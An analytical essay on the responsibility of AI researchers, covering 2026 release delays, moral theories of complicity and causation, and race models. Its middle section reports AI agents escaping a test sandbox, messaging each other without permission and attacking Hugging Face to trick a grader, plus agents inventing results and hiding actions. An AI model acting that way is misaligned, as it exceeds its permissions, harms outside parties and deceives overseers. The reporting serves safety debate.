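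Jain said the company also wants its models to be safe in internal use, but sets an "extremely high bar" when it ships them to users. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* also quotes Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, who welcomed the decision but wanted independent regulators to check safety. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) also gives OpenAI credit and argues that no private company should have the final say over such a release.

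A government has already made this kind of decision, and it went badly. On the evening of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique worked only in one narrow case, that it would probably draw similar abilities out of rival models such as GPT-5.5, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

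Anthropic had a point, because AISI had found jailbreaks for every system it tested. If jailbreaks were enough to stop a release, no frontier model would be on sale. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the order arbitrary because the government had no formal tests or agreed thresholds and acted only after the release. The administration was also in a public feud with Anthropic, so it is hard to know whether safety was the real reason for the order. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted the ban on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and that access returned the next day.

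Officials also influenced a release before it happened. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that in late June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI at first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of government-vetted organisations. An executive order that month had not made licensing compulsory, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the official framework is voluntary only in name. If so, companies no longer make release decisions alone, and the halt assumption also depends on officials.

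In November Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some thought the problems were fixable and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even at a cost. The models existed but were not on sale, which is some evidence that leaders do wait. It doesn't show how long they will wait, and some of the employees feared that executives would put profits first.

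These cases come mainly from two companies that publicise their caution. An assessment covered by Axios found a wide gap between the three leading developers and the rest. It reported that xAI and Meta lacked commitments to safety monitoring, and that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published no safety framework. Anyone relying on every developer to wait is relying on these companies too. Public announcements are also a biased sample, because a company has much more reason to announce that it held a model back than that it overruled its safety staff.

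The record is too small to yield a probability, but it makes it hard to defend 10/11 confidence that everyone will wait. Short delays also limit how much harm solving visible problems can do. If leaders would hold a system back for three months over a visible problem and then release it anyway, solving that problem immediately brings the release forward by at most three months. In Wei Dai's argument, leaders wait until the problem is solved, but the delays of 2026 lasted weeks or months and often ended with a safeguard or a restriction instead of a solution.

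Leaders might become more patient as the danger grows. A company that releases a model with a moderate known fault may not be willing to release one it believes could kill everybody. But more powerful systems also have more commercial and military value, which increases the temptation to release them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a common belief among employees of the leading companies that no laboratory can realistically slow down alone.

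### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could solve difficult cybersecurity problems. The models ran as a large number of agents, programs that pursue a task without step-by-step instructions, in an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal off from the internet. Many of the agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. A research prototype that OpenAI had never released led the effort, and the only other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol.

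METR and Redwood Research, which investigated part of the incident at OpenAI's request, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic marking worked. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended, and they wanted to trick the marking system into accepting those answers. Early accounts, such as Fortune (2026), had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

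OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents were behind the attack, which peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. An internal alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its agents were responsible. It said so publicly on 21 July.

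In the LessWrong exchange of November 2025, one participant argued that a more capable AI does harm only if other people deploy it too early or fail to secure it. Hugging Face was harmed before anyone had decided to release the model that led the attack, and nobody had stolen it. Decisions by OpenAI's staff did matter, because they ran the models without the safeguards used in its public products, gave some of them far more room to reason than any customer gets, and relied on monitoring that failed. But every company tests its models, and tests of dangerous abilities often require weaker safeguards, because testers learn little about what a model can do if it refuses to try. Someone who helps build a frontier model can be almost certain that others will run such tests, whereas a reckless release is only possible.

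The incident might still count in favour of testing. It did far less damage than a catastrophe would, and it exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. The company has since improved that monitoring and isolated its test systems better. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites an insider who said the incident had started a broader change in how the companies think about safety. If the same fault had first appeared in a released model, the damage could have been much worse. But a test lowers the total risk only if the company can contain it, and OpenAI failed to contain this one and didn't notice for a week.

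There have been other such incidents. Two months earlier, METR had published a study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The Decoder reports that the study documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from restricted environments and some by inventing results or hiding what they had done. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in its own cybersecurity tests, most of them by Mythos 5.

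Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, expects these behaviours to become more serious as models improve, unless companies change how they train them. Trial-and-error training favours whatever earns a reward, including tricks the trainers never intended, and more capable models are better at finding those tricks. He presents this as a hypothesis. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic reply that stronger models usually follow their users' intentions more closely, but concede that the consequences can be worse when one does not. Both views could be right, because if lapses become half as common but ten times as damaging, the expected harm is five times as great.

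This also weakens the case for keeping dangerous models in-house, an option that staff at both companies have discussed. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Cancelling a release removes some of the risk, but the model can still cause harm if the company keeps using it. OpenAI paused training after the attack, but on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. For researchers who rely on other people's caution, the decision to start such a training run may matter more than the later decision about release, and outsiders usually learn of it only after training has begun.

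## Moral responsibility for what others do with one's work

Counting other people's likely decisions in an estimate of expected harm doesn't settle how far a researcher is to blame for the result.

Suppose an electrician wires a block of flats carelessly, creating a 1 percent chance of a fire that kills ten people. A shopkeeper sells petrol to an angry customer, who has a 1 percent chance of using it to burn down a similar block and kill ten people there. Each act causes 0.1 expected deaths. If both blocks burn, nearly everyone will blame the electrician for the first fire. Most people will blame the arsonist for the second, and they may disagree about whether the shopkeeper deserves any blame. Capabilities researchers who say that others decide how to use AI are in effect comparing themselves to the shopkeeper.

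### George the chemist

Consequentialists see no basic difference between the electrician and the shopkeeper, for reasons that Bernard Williams (1973) explains in *Utilitarianism for and against*, although he rejects the view. They compare the world with an act to the world without it, so it makes no difference to them whether the act leads to harm through faulty wiring or through another person's decision. On this view, people are just as responsible for harm they fail to prevent as for harm they cause, which Williams calls negative responsibility. He thinks this appeals to high-minded people because it extends the idea of impartiality from who suffers a harm to who produces it.

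A consequentialist could still punish the arsonist and not the shopkeeper, if that prevents more fires. J. J. C. Smart, who defends utilitarianism in the same book, treats praise and blame as tools for getting good results. Williams replies that blame works on people who think about whether they deserve it, so it would lose some of its effect if everyone knew that the people blaming them cared only about results.

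His best-known example is George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. George is in poor health and can't find a job, and his small children are suffering because his wife has to support the family. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older chemist answers that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the post will otherwise go to a keener young chemist who would push the research harder.

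Williams thinks utilitarians would find it obvious that George should accept, and that they would be wrong. George is committed to opposing these weapons, and sees that as part of what his life is about. Williams finds it absurd to demand that he drop this commitment because other people's plans mean that accepting would have better consequences, and calls the demand an attack on his integrity. Counting George's misery among the consequences doesn't answer the objection, because if accepting is otherwise for the best, a utilitarian has to regard his guilt as irrational and can't let it decide the matter.

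Williams allows that other people's acts can be one's business. In his second example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain tells a visitor named Jim that if he kills one, the other nineteen will go free. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably, though not obviously, right that Jim should do it. He thinks it may matter that the villagers are standing there, whereas victims in other cases may be hypothetical or in the future. The possible victims of AI are hypothetical or in the future, like those of George's laboratory, but there could be billions of them, so neither example is a safe guide to work on AI.

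Integrity also protects commitments that Williams might not have wanted to protect. The commitments he lists include a cause, a career and the pursuit of danger. An engineer who has wanted to build AGI since childhood could say that stopping would be an attack on their integrity, just as George could say that taking the job would be an attack on his. Williams's argument explains why someone who opposes capabilities work may refuse to do it even if a keener rival steps in, but it gives an enthusiast no reason to refuse.

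### When a later choice breaks the chain

Courts in Britain, the United States and the Commonwealth give special weight to another person's choice when deciding who caused a harm. In a 1959 book, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that this follows common sense, and Honoré summarised the position in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005). Suppose somebody wrongfully blocks a footpath, so a walker has to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. The person who blocked the path is responsible if the walker falls in, but if a passer-by throws the walker in, most people would attribute the injury to the passer-by.

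Honoré defends this limit partly because it lets people have achievements and failures of their own. Without it, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to the parent, the teacher and the doctor who made it possible.

The conditions are strict, however. According to the encyclopedia's current entry, also called *Causation in the Law*, a later person's act ends the earlier person's liability only if the later person

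- acts independently of any motive that the earlier person supplied;
- is highly culpable, which usually means intending the harm and sometimes means being reckless about it, but never means mere negligence;
- acts voluntarily and without coercion;
- is a responsible agent, so not a small child, for example.

Company leaders don't intend a catastrophe. If they release a dangerous system, they will probably be reckless, negligent or honestly mistaken. Only recklessness, the worst of the three, could break the chain of causation and so protect an engineer who relies on this rule. The rule would offer little protection in a case like the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI intended, because the law doesn't treat a model as a responsible agent and carelessness by staff doesn't break the chain.

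Other people can also be to blame for a harm even if the leaders are fully to blame for it. When several people's wrongful acts combine to cause one harm, courts commonly hold each of them liable for all of it.

Honoré reports two complaints that critics make about his and Hart's account. The first is that the criteria are too vague for hard cases. If a careless driver injures a pedestrian and a hospital then gives the wrong treatment, it is unclear whether the hospital's mistake was abnormal enough to break the causal chain. The second, more serious complaint is that a deliberate act is often the best explanation of a harm but may not be the only thing that deserves blame. An investigator would rightly name an arsonist as the cause of a fire, rather than the shopkeeper who sold him the petrol, because most sales of petrol end harmlessly. If the shopkeeper had heard him threaten to burn the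 building down, the explanation would be the same, but the shopkeeper would be partly to blame.

The philosopher Alan Gewirth turned the idea into a moral principle in a 1981 paper. Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) sets out his example, in which terrorists threaten to blow up a city unless a man named Abrams tortures his own mother to death. Gewirth says Abrams must refuse. He rejects three familiar justifications for refusing, including that Abrams would only be letting the city's people die, and argues instead that the terrorists alone would be morally responsible for the deaths. His "principle of the intervening action" holds that when someone's act or inaction leads to harm only through the action of a second person, who knows the circumstances and either intends the harm or causes it recklessly, only the second person is morally responsible for it.

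Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, tests the principle with a much less important demand, in which the terrorists want only Abrams's watch. If he refuses and they destroy the city, the principle still implies that he bears no responsibility, which is hard to believe. Green considers limiting the principle to cases where meeting the demand would violate somebody's rights, but it is unclear why a principle that is wrong in other cases should be right in these.

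Even with that limit, the principle would not help capabilities researchers, because Abrams is refusing to do something terrible, whereas they want permission to do something optional. Without the limit, the principle would also absolve anyone who knowingly sold the terrorists their explosives.

### Doing, enabling and allowing

Another approach is to look at how an act is connected to the harm. In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland use versions of a case in which a cart is on a hill and Tom is sitting at the bottom.

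| Case | What John does | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Push | Pushes the cart, which hits Tom | Doing harm |
| Stayback | Fails to put a rock in the way of a rolling cart | Allowing harm |
| Remove | Takes away a rock that would have stopped a rolling cart | Enabling harm |
| Interpose | Puts down a rock that stops Tom from getting out of the way | Enabling harm |

Philosophers agree about the first two cases. They traditionally recognised only doing and allowing harm, and disagreed about which category the other cases belong in. Philippa Foot would say that John merely allows the harm in Remove, because the cart was already rolling, while Jonathan Bennett and Warren Quinn would say that he does it. Barry and colleagues add a third category, enabling. For them, someone who does harm starts a complete causal process that leads to it, while someone who enables harm also acts, but no complete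 process runs from the act to the harm.

Their surveys found that people generally see enabling as separate from doing and allowing. When participants decided how much John should compensate Tom, they treated enabling more like doing if John was culpable and more like allowing if he was innocent. This is evidence about what people think rather than about what is right, but it suggests that the category alone doesn't settle the matter. People also consider what John knew and intended.

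The case Remove closely matches Wei Dai's worry about safety research. If a visible fault is the only thing holding back the release of a dangerous system, a researcher who fixes it is like the person who takes away the rock holding back the cart. A capabilities engineer fits the cases less well, and is more like someone who builds the cart and leaves it at the top of the hill, where somebody else will decide whether to push it.

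The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes the best-known challenge to all such distinctions, an argument by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones means to drown his own cousin, but finds him already unconscious under the water and watches him die. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concludes that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

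Quinn has a good reply, which is that the distinction between doing and allowing harm concerns how much it takes to justify an act. A good enough reason might excuse letting someone die without excusing killing, but when there is no good reason, both may be equally bad. If he is right and enabling resembles allowing, people who only enable others to build dangerous AI still have to justify it, though they can do so more easily than those who build it.

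The same encyclopedia entry has an example that bears on replaceability. Franz, an SS officer, tortures a prisoner to death. If he had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Frances Howard-Snyder, who devised the case, says that Hans's presence does not make Franz's act any less wrong. An act can therefore make no difference to the outcome and still be a serious wrong, at least when it is plainly a case of doing harm.

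### Taking part in other people's wrongs

Theories of complicity are about people who contribute to what others do. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, writes that most people learn as children to assume they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled it. But a large group can do terrible things even when each member can truthfully say that they made no difference and had no control.

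Kutz (2000) argues in *Complicity* that people are accountable for a collective harm if they intentionally do their part in the group's project, even if their part made no difference. The book begins with a bank robbery in which a guard dies. The driver knew he was helping with a robbery but didn't know the target was a bank. A gun dealer should have checked the customer's police record before selling the robbers a shotgun, but didn't. The driver is a participant because he meant to take part in a robbery. The dealer had no such intention, so any blame he deserves must be for something else, such as carelessness.

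Critics think the theory is too narrow here. Under it, a dealer who knew what the shotgun was for, but cared only about the price, would not have joined the robbers' project either. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, finds Kutz's principle an attractive starting point but argues for widening it to cover people who participate knowingly.

Lepora and Goodin (2013) also argue, in *On Complicity and Compromise*, that someone who knowingly contributes to another person's wrong is complicit, even without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose or joining in the act. How much blame the contributor deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible they are for contributing, how large their contribution is, and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. Shared purpose must add to the blame rather than multiply it, because otherwise a dealer who knowingly supplies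 a robber but has no interest in the robbery would deserve none.

*On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review by Hugo Slim, lists some factors that determine the size of a contribution, including how essential it was, how close it was to the wrong and whether it could be reversed. People who do part of the wrong themselves, like the getaway driver in a robbery, are full partners in the harm and not just accomplices. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the example of consultants who adapt and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people.

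But complicity requires someone else to have done wrong. If a company takes every precaution that experts recommend and releases a system in good faith, and the system kills millions of people, there may be no wrongdoer for the engineers to be accomplices of. The question would then be whether each person involved, including the leaders, was wrong to take part in creating the risk. This is a serious gap in explanations based on complicity, because many people who fear AI expect a disaster to result from an honest mistake.

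### What scientists should foresee

The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in 2003 that scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to be reckless, by knowingly taking unreasonable risks, or negligent, by overlooking risks they should have noticed. She rejected the claim, which scientists sometimes make, that they are exempt because their job is to discover things and society's job is to decide what to do with them. In her view, scientists could hand this duty to somebody else only by accepting much closer supervision of their work. By her standard, they are responsible only for what they could reasonably foresee, so James Chadwick would not be at fault for discovering the neutron in 1932, years before anyone knew that uranium could split.

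What counts as reasonable depends partly on what other scientists can see. This standard is fair to individuals, but it can excuse an entire field that ignores a warning.

John Forge, another philosopher, takes a stricter view of weapons research. In *Designed to Kill* (2012), he argues that it is wrong because it produces the means to harm people, and that a just cause today doesn't justify it because the designs will outlast the cause. People who think that some countries need weapons to deter attack will disagree. AI companies mostly aim to build something useful, so his first argument doesn't apply to them. His second does, because a researcher who trusts a company's present leaders can't know who will control its models and methods in ten years.

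The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a change of this kind during the Second World War. He worked on the atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first, and in *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he says this was his only reason. He arrived at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in early 1944. That March, he heard General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Late in the year it became clear that Germany had given up its bomb project, so Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers accused him of being a Soviet spy, but he refuted the charge and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The museum calls him the only scientist who left on moral grounds.

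*Rotblat Account* describes why others stayed. The most common reason was that they were curious whether the calculations were right and wanted to see the test before joining any debate about using the bomb. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all of these were a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. This is only his impression, published forty years later. But waiting for the test was plainly risky, because the United States bombed Hiroshima only three weeks after it.

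Rotblat's departure didn't stop the bomb, so anyone who thinks he was right to leave probably has a reason like Kutz's or Williams's. Leaving didn't undo his earlier contribution either. As Reagle notes, someone who helps to plan a robbery and then backs out is no longer a full partner but is still an accomplice. Rotblat himself concluded that even pure research is soon applied, and that he wanted to choose how his own was used. He moved into medical physics and spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons. He admitted he couldn't promise to behave differently if a similar situation arose.

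Yoshua Bengio has judged his own work on deep learning in similar terms. In CBS News' November 2026 interview *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he said he "should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier". He had wanted to find simple principles that explain intelligence, much as the laws of physics explain the physical world. He said that, like most people, he paid attention to the good side of his work and too little to its possible consequences.

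Bengio accuses himself of inattention, a form of negligence, but doesn't say that the research was wrong when he did it or give a date by which he should have known. The foreseeable use of his 2014 work on attention was translation. However, Bostrom had described superintelligence as a danger to humanity 12 years earlier, so anyone who looked for a general warning could have found one. Bengio did nothing unusual by the standard of what most machine-learning researchers then believed. A standard based on what a careful reader could have found out would support his self-criticism, though the same criticism would apply to nearly everyone in the field.

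### Four people and one disaster

Suppose that a company's leaders know that their safety staff consider a new system dangerous. They release it anyway, and many people die. Four people contributed to the system:

- a theorist published an idea that the company used years later;
- an engineer worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training;
- a safety researcher developed a method that fixed a fault and made the system easier to sell;
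- a supplier provided the chips.

Gewirth would hold none of the four responsible, because the leaders were reckless. A consequentialist would assess each of the four by the expected effects of their work, regardless of who made the final decision. The other positions distinguish among the four.

| | Doing or enabling | Kutz: did they take part? | Lepora and Goodin: did they knowingly contribute? |
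|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | Enabling at most | No | Only if such a use was foreseeable |
| Pretraining engineer | Somewhere between the two | Yes, if release was part of the plan they shared | Yes, and the contribution was close to the harm |
| Safety researcher | Enabling, if the fault was holding back the release | Yes as an employee, probably not as an outsider | Perhaps, but without sharing the leaders' purpose |
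| Chip supplier | Enabling | Not merely by selling | Yes, if the supplier knew what the chips were for |

Foresight matters most for the theorist. Unlike Linnainmaa in 1970, someone who now publishes a way to train frontier models at a tenth of the cost knows who will use it. The supplier's responsibility also depends on what the supplier knew or ought to have checked. Kutz's gun dealer didn't know his customers were robbers, but he was at fault for not checking.

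It can be hard to say exactly what someone should have foreseen. One legal theory holds people responsible only for the type of harm they made more likely, but this leaves it unclear whether falling into a canal and being pushed in are the same type. In 2025, an engineer who expected criminals to misuse a model might not have expected the model to attack another company by itself during a test, but after the events of July 2026, frontier engineers can no longer say they had no warning.

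The safety researcher and the engineer may have contributed to the same release, but they differ mainly in purpose, because the researcher was trying to make the system safer. If the researcher reasonably believed that the method would help, people would probably judge the case much as they judged innocent enabling in the surveys. Good intentions are less of an excuse if the researcher knew that the fault was the only thing holding back the release. Bengio told CBS News that even the safety staff of AI companies are "in some ways" contributing to the danger. They do contribute causally, but that doesn't make them as blameworthy as the leaders.

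The supplier is further from the disaster than the engineer but may have contributed more to it, because a company that makes most of the world's AI chips could slow every frontier developer at once, while the engineer is one of thousands. Lepora and Goodin's formula gives no weights for closeness and size of contribution, so it doesn't settle which of the two is more responsible. They differ less in closeness if the supplier sends its own engineers to design the customer's training cluster, because those engineers would resemble the consultants who installed the database.

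One question about alternatives is whether somebody else would have done the work. This matters a great deal to consequentialists, but the case of Franz and Hans suggests that it is a poor excuse for a person who does the harm directly. The other question is what else the person could have done. George had children to feed and no other offers, so most people would forgive him for taking the job. An experienced pretraining engineer can usually find well-paid work elsewhere, and a supplier with more orders than it can fill could refuse a reckless customer at little cost.

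## Building AI, or joining those who build it, because others will do so anyway

In Williams's story, the older chemist tells George that a keener man will take the weapons job if he refuses it. Some people who fear AI give much the same reason for founding AI companies. They expect somebody to build dangerous AI soon whatever they do, so they think careful people should lead. This argument can be good, but only if others will go ahead anyway, the careful company is safer, and its arrival doesn't make everyone else hurry.

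Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if a careful company leads the field when AI becomes dangerous, and 20 percent if a careless one does. If every existing company is careless, the risk is 20 percent. A careful newcomer with an even chance of leading cuts it to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 percent. But one more competitor also gives every company a reason to take less care. If the added competition raises the risk by five percentage points, it cancels the benefit, and if it raises the risk by more, the world would be safer without the newcomer.

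| Chance that the newcomer leads | Risk if it leads | Overall risk, ignoring added competition | Added risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| 20% | 10% | 18% | 2 points |
| 50% | 18% | 19% | 1 point |

The last row describes a company only slightly safer than its rivals. If its founders believe the top row describes their company, they will tolerate five times as much added competition as they should.

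The benefit of starting a new company also depends on what its founders could have done instead. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021. If founders like these could have lowered a careless company's risk from 20 to 16 percent by staying and improving it, starting their own would lower the risk by at most one further percentage point, rather than five.

### A model of the race

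*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the effect of competition among several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

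A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 0, no team minds who wins, and if e is 1, each team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's skill, and that the most skilled team leads the next by Δ. If the leader sets its safety at s, the runner-up can overtake it by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s, where e is the enmity between teams. So the runner-up holds back only if s is no greater than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can set its safety no higher than 0.2 without being overtaken, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is 0.5, the chance falls to 60 percent, and if enmity is 0.2 or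 less, the leader can be perfectly safe and still win.

Now suppose that no team knows any skill levels, even its own. Let n be the number of teams and M the highest possible skill. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/M, and winning is worth e × s more to it than losing. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous by x in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

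s = M / (n × e),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the average chance of disaster when M is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows who is ahead | Everybody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Disaster is more likely when there are more teams and more enmity between them. It is less likely when M is higher, because skill then matters more than recklessness in deciding the race. Disaster is also more likely when teams know who is ahead, which Armstrong and his co-authors found surprising. That result concerns only knowledge of the teams' skill, so it is not a reason to avoid telling rivals about safety methods.

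In the paper every team has the same enmity, which leaves out the careful newcomer, but the same reasoning works for teams that differ. Suppose that two developers with an enmity of 1 are racing, that nobody knows who is ahead, and that M is 1, so the risk is 50 percent. A third developer joins, equally skilled on average, that cares only about preventing a disaster. Its best choice is a safety level of 0.68, with which it wins 14 percent of the time. If it chose perfect safety, it would almost never win, and a more dangerous rival would. The other two respond to the extra competition by lowering their safety from 0.50 to 0.43, and the risk rises slightly, to 54 percent. If the third developer had been as hostile as the others, the risk would have risen to 67 percent.

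If the careful developer replaces one of the two hostile ones instead of joining them, the risk falls from 50 to 12 percent. In this model, making an existing competitor careful is therefore much better than adding a careful one. A newcomer could still lower the risk if it was far more skilled than its rivals or changed what they wanted, but the model includes neither possibility.

### Amodei's middle way

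Anthropic's strategy depends on changing what rivals do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive describes a "middle way" between not building AI, which he thinks would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, and building it recklessly fast. Anthropic therefore tries to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, so that others have to compete on safety, which Amodei calls a race to the top.

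Amodei explained how this works two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When somebody joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He believes a company run this way can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be without that company. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

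The blogger Zvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks even the best company's safety work is far from adequate, which would make this a bad trade. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place while speeding up the race less. Amodei agrees, but says the example would be less powerful. The case for Anthropic depends on how much it has improved its rivals' safety compared with how much it has sped them up, and neither of them measures these effects.

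By September 2026 Amodei had decided that careful building was not enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also worried him. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over much of the internet's machinery and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

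1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and has since begun working with them. An agreement between companies requires the other companies' participation and, because competition law restricts such deals, some help from government. The international agreements require China's participation. So the one measure Anthropic could take alone makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't slow anything down. Amodei also says that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

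### The China problem

Amodei wants to keep China from overtaking the United States during a slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protect models better against theft, and stop rivals from training models on the outputs of American ones without permission. This fits Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, which argues that democracies must lead in AI and already have far more computing power.

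The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out a tension between Amodei's wish for the United States to slow down and his wish for it to widen its lead. The article draws on a model of a two-sided race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. The model has four versions: both sides pause, both race, both would rather pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. Amodei wants export controls to prevent the last of these. But in the model, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.

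That finding is a reason to tell Chinese officials more about accidents and dangerous behaviour. Export controls can still gain time, because a follower with too few chips takes longer to catch up, however motivated it is. But they may also convince Chinese leaders that talk of safety is a way to hold their country back. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times described Amodei's proposal in roughly those terms.

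A joint slowdown would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles from satellite images, but they can't tell from outside whether a data centre is training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Amodei therefore lists four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Amodei relies too little on China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if China's leaders seemed determined to race whatever happened, and then as slowly as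 the United States could without losing.

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he has also written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the American lead is shorter than that, even he would need an agreement with China to get that much time. The prospects are mixed. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported his proposal, while President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". But the same month, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed.

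### Whether companies are free to slow down alone

Two months before his essay, Amodei had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement that asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI. It warns that automated research could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control, and says that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" down. Nolan points out that it does not ask any company to slow down now.

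Support varied between companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi quotes a count from the evening the statement appeared, which divides each company's signatures by its number of staff on LinkedIn. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Zvi notes that a much larger share of the best-known people had signed. Nate Soares called the statement progress but thought it played down the danger. If experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, somebody would close it immediately.

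An obvious objection is that the signatories include people who run these companies, and neither competitive pressure nor the statement forbids them from slowing down tomorrow. A company that slows down alone also takes less legal risk than several that agree to do so together, which could break antitrust rules. One signatory, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Zvi thinks companies would profit from moving resources from capabilities to safety, because they would sell more if customers could trust their models.

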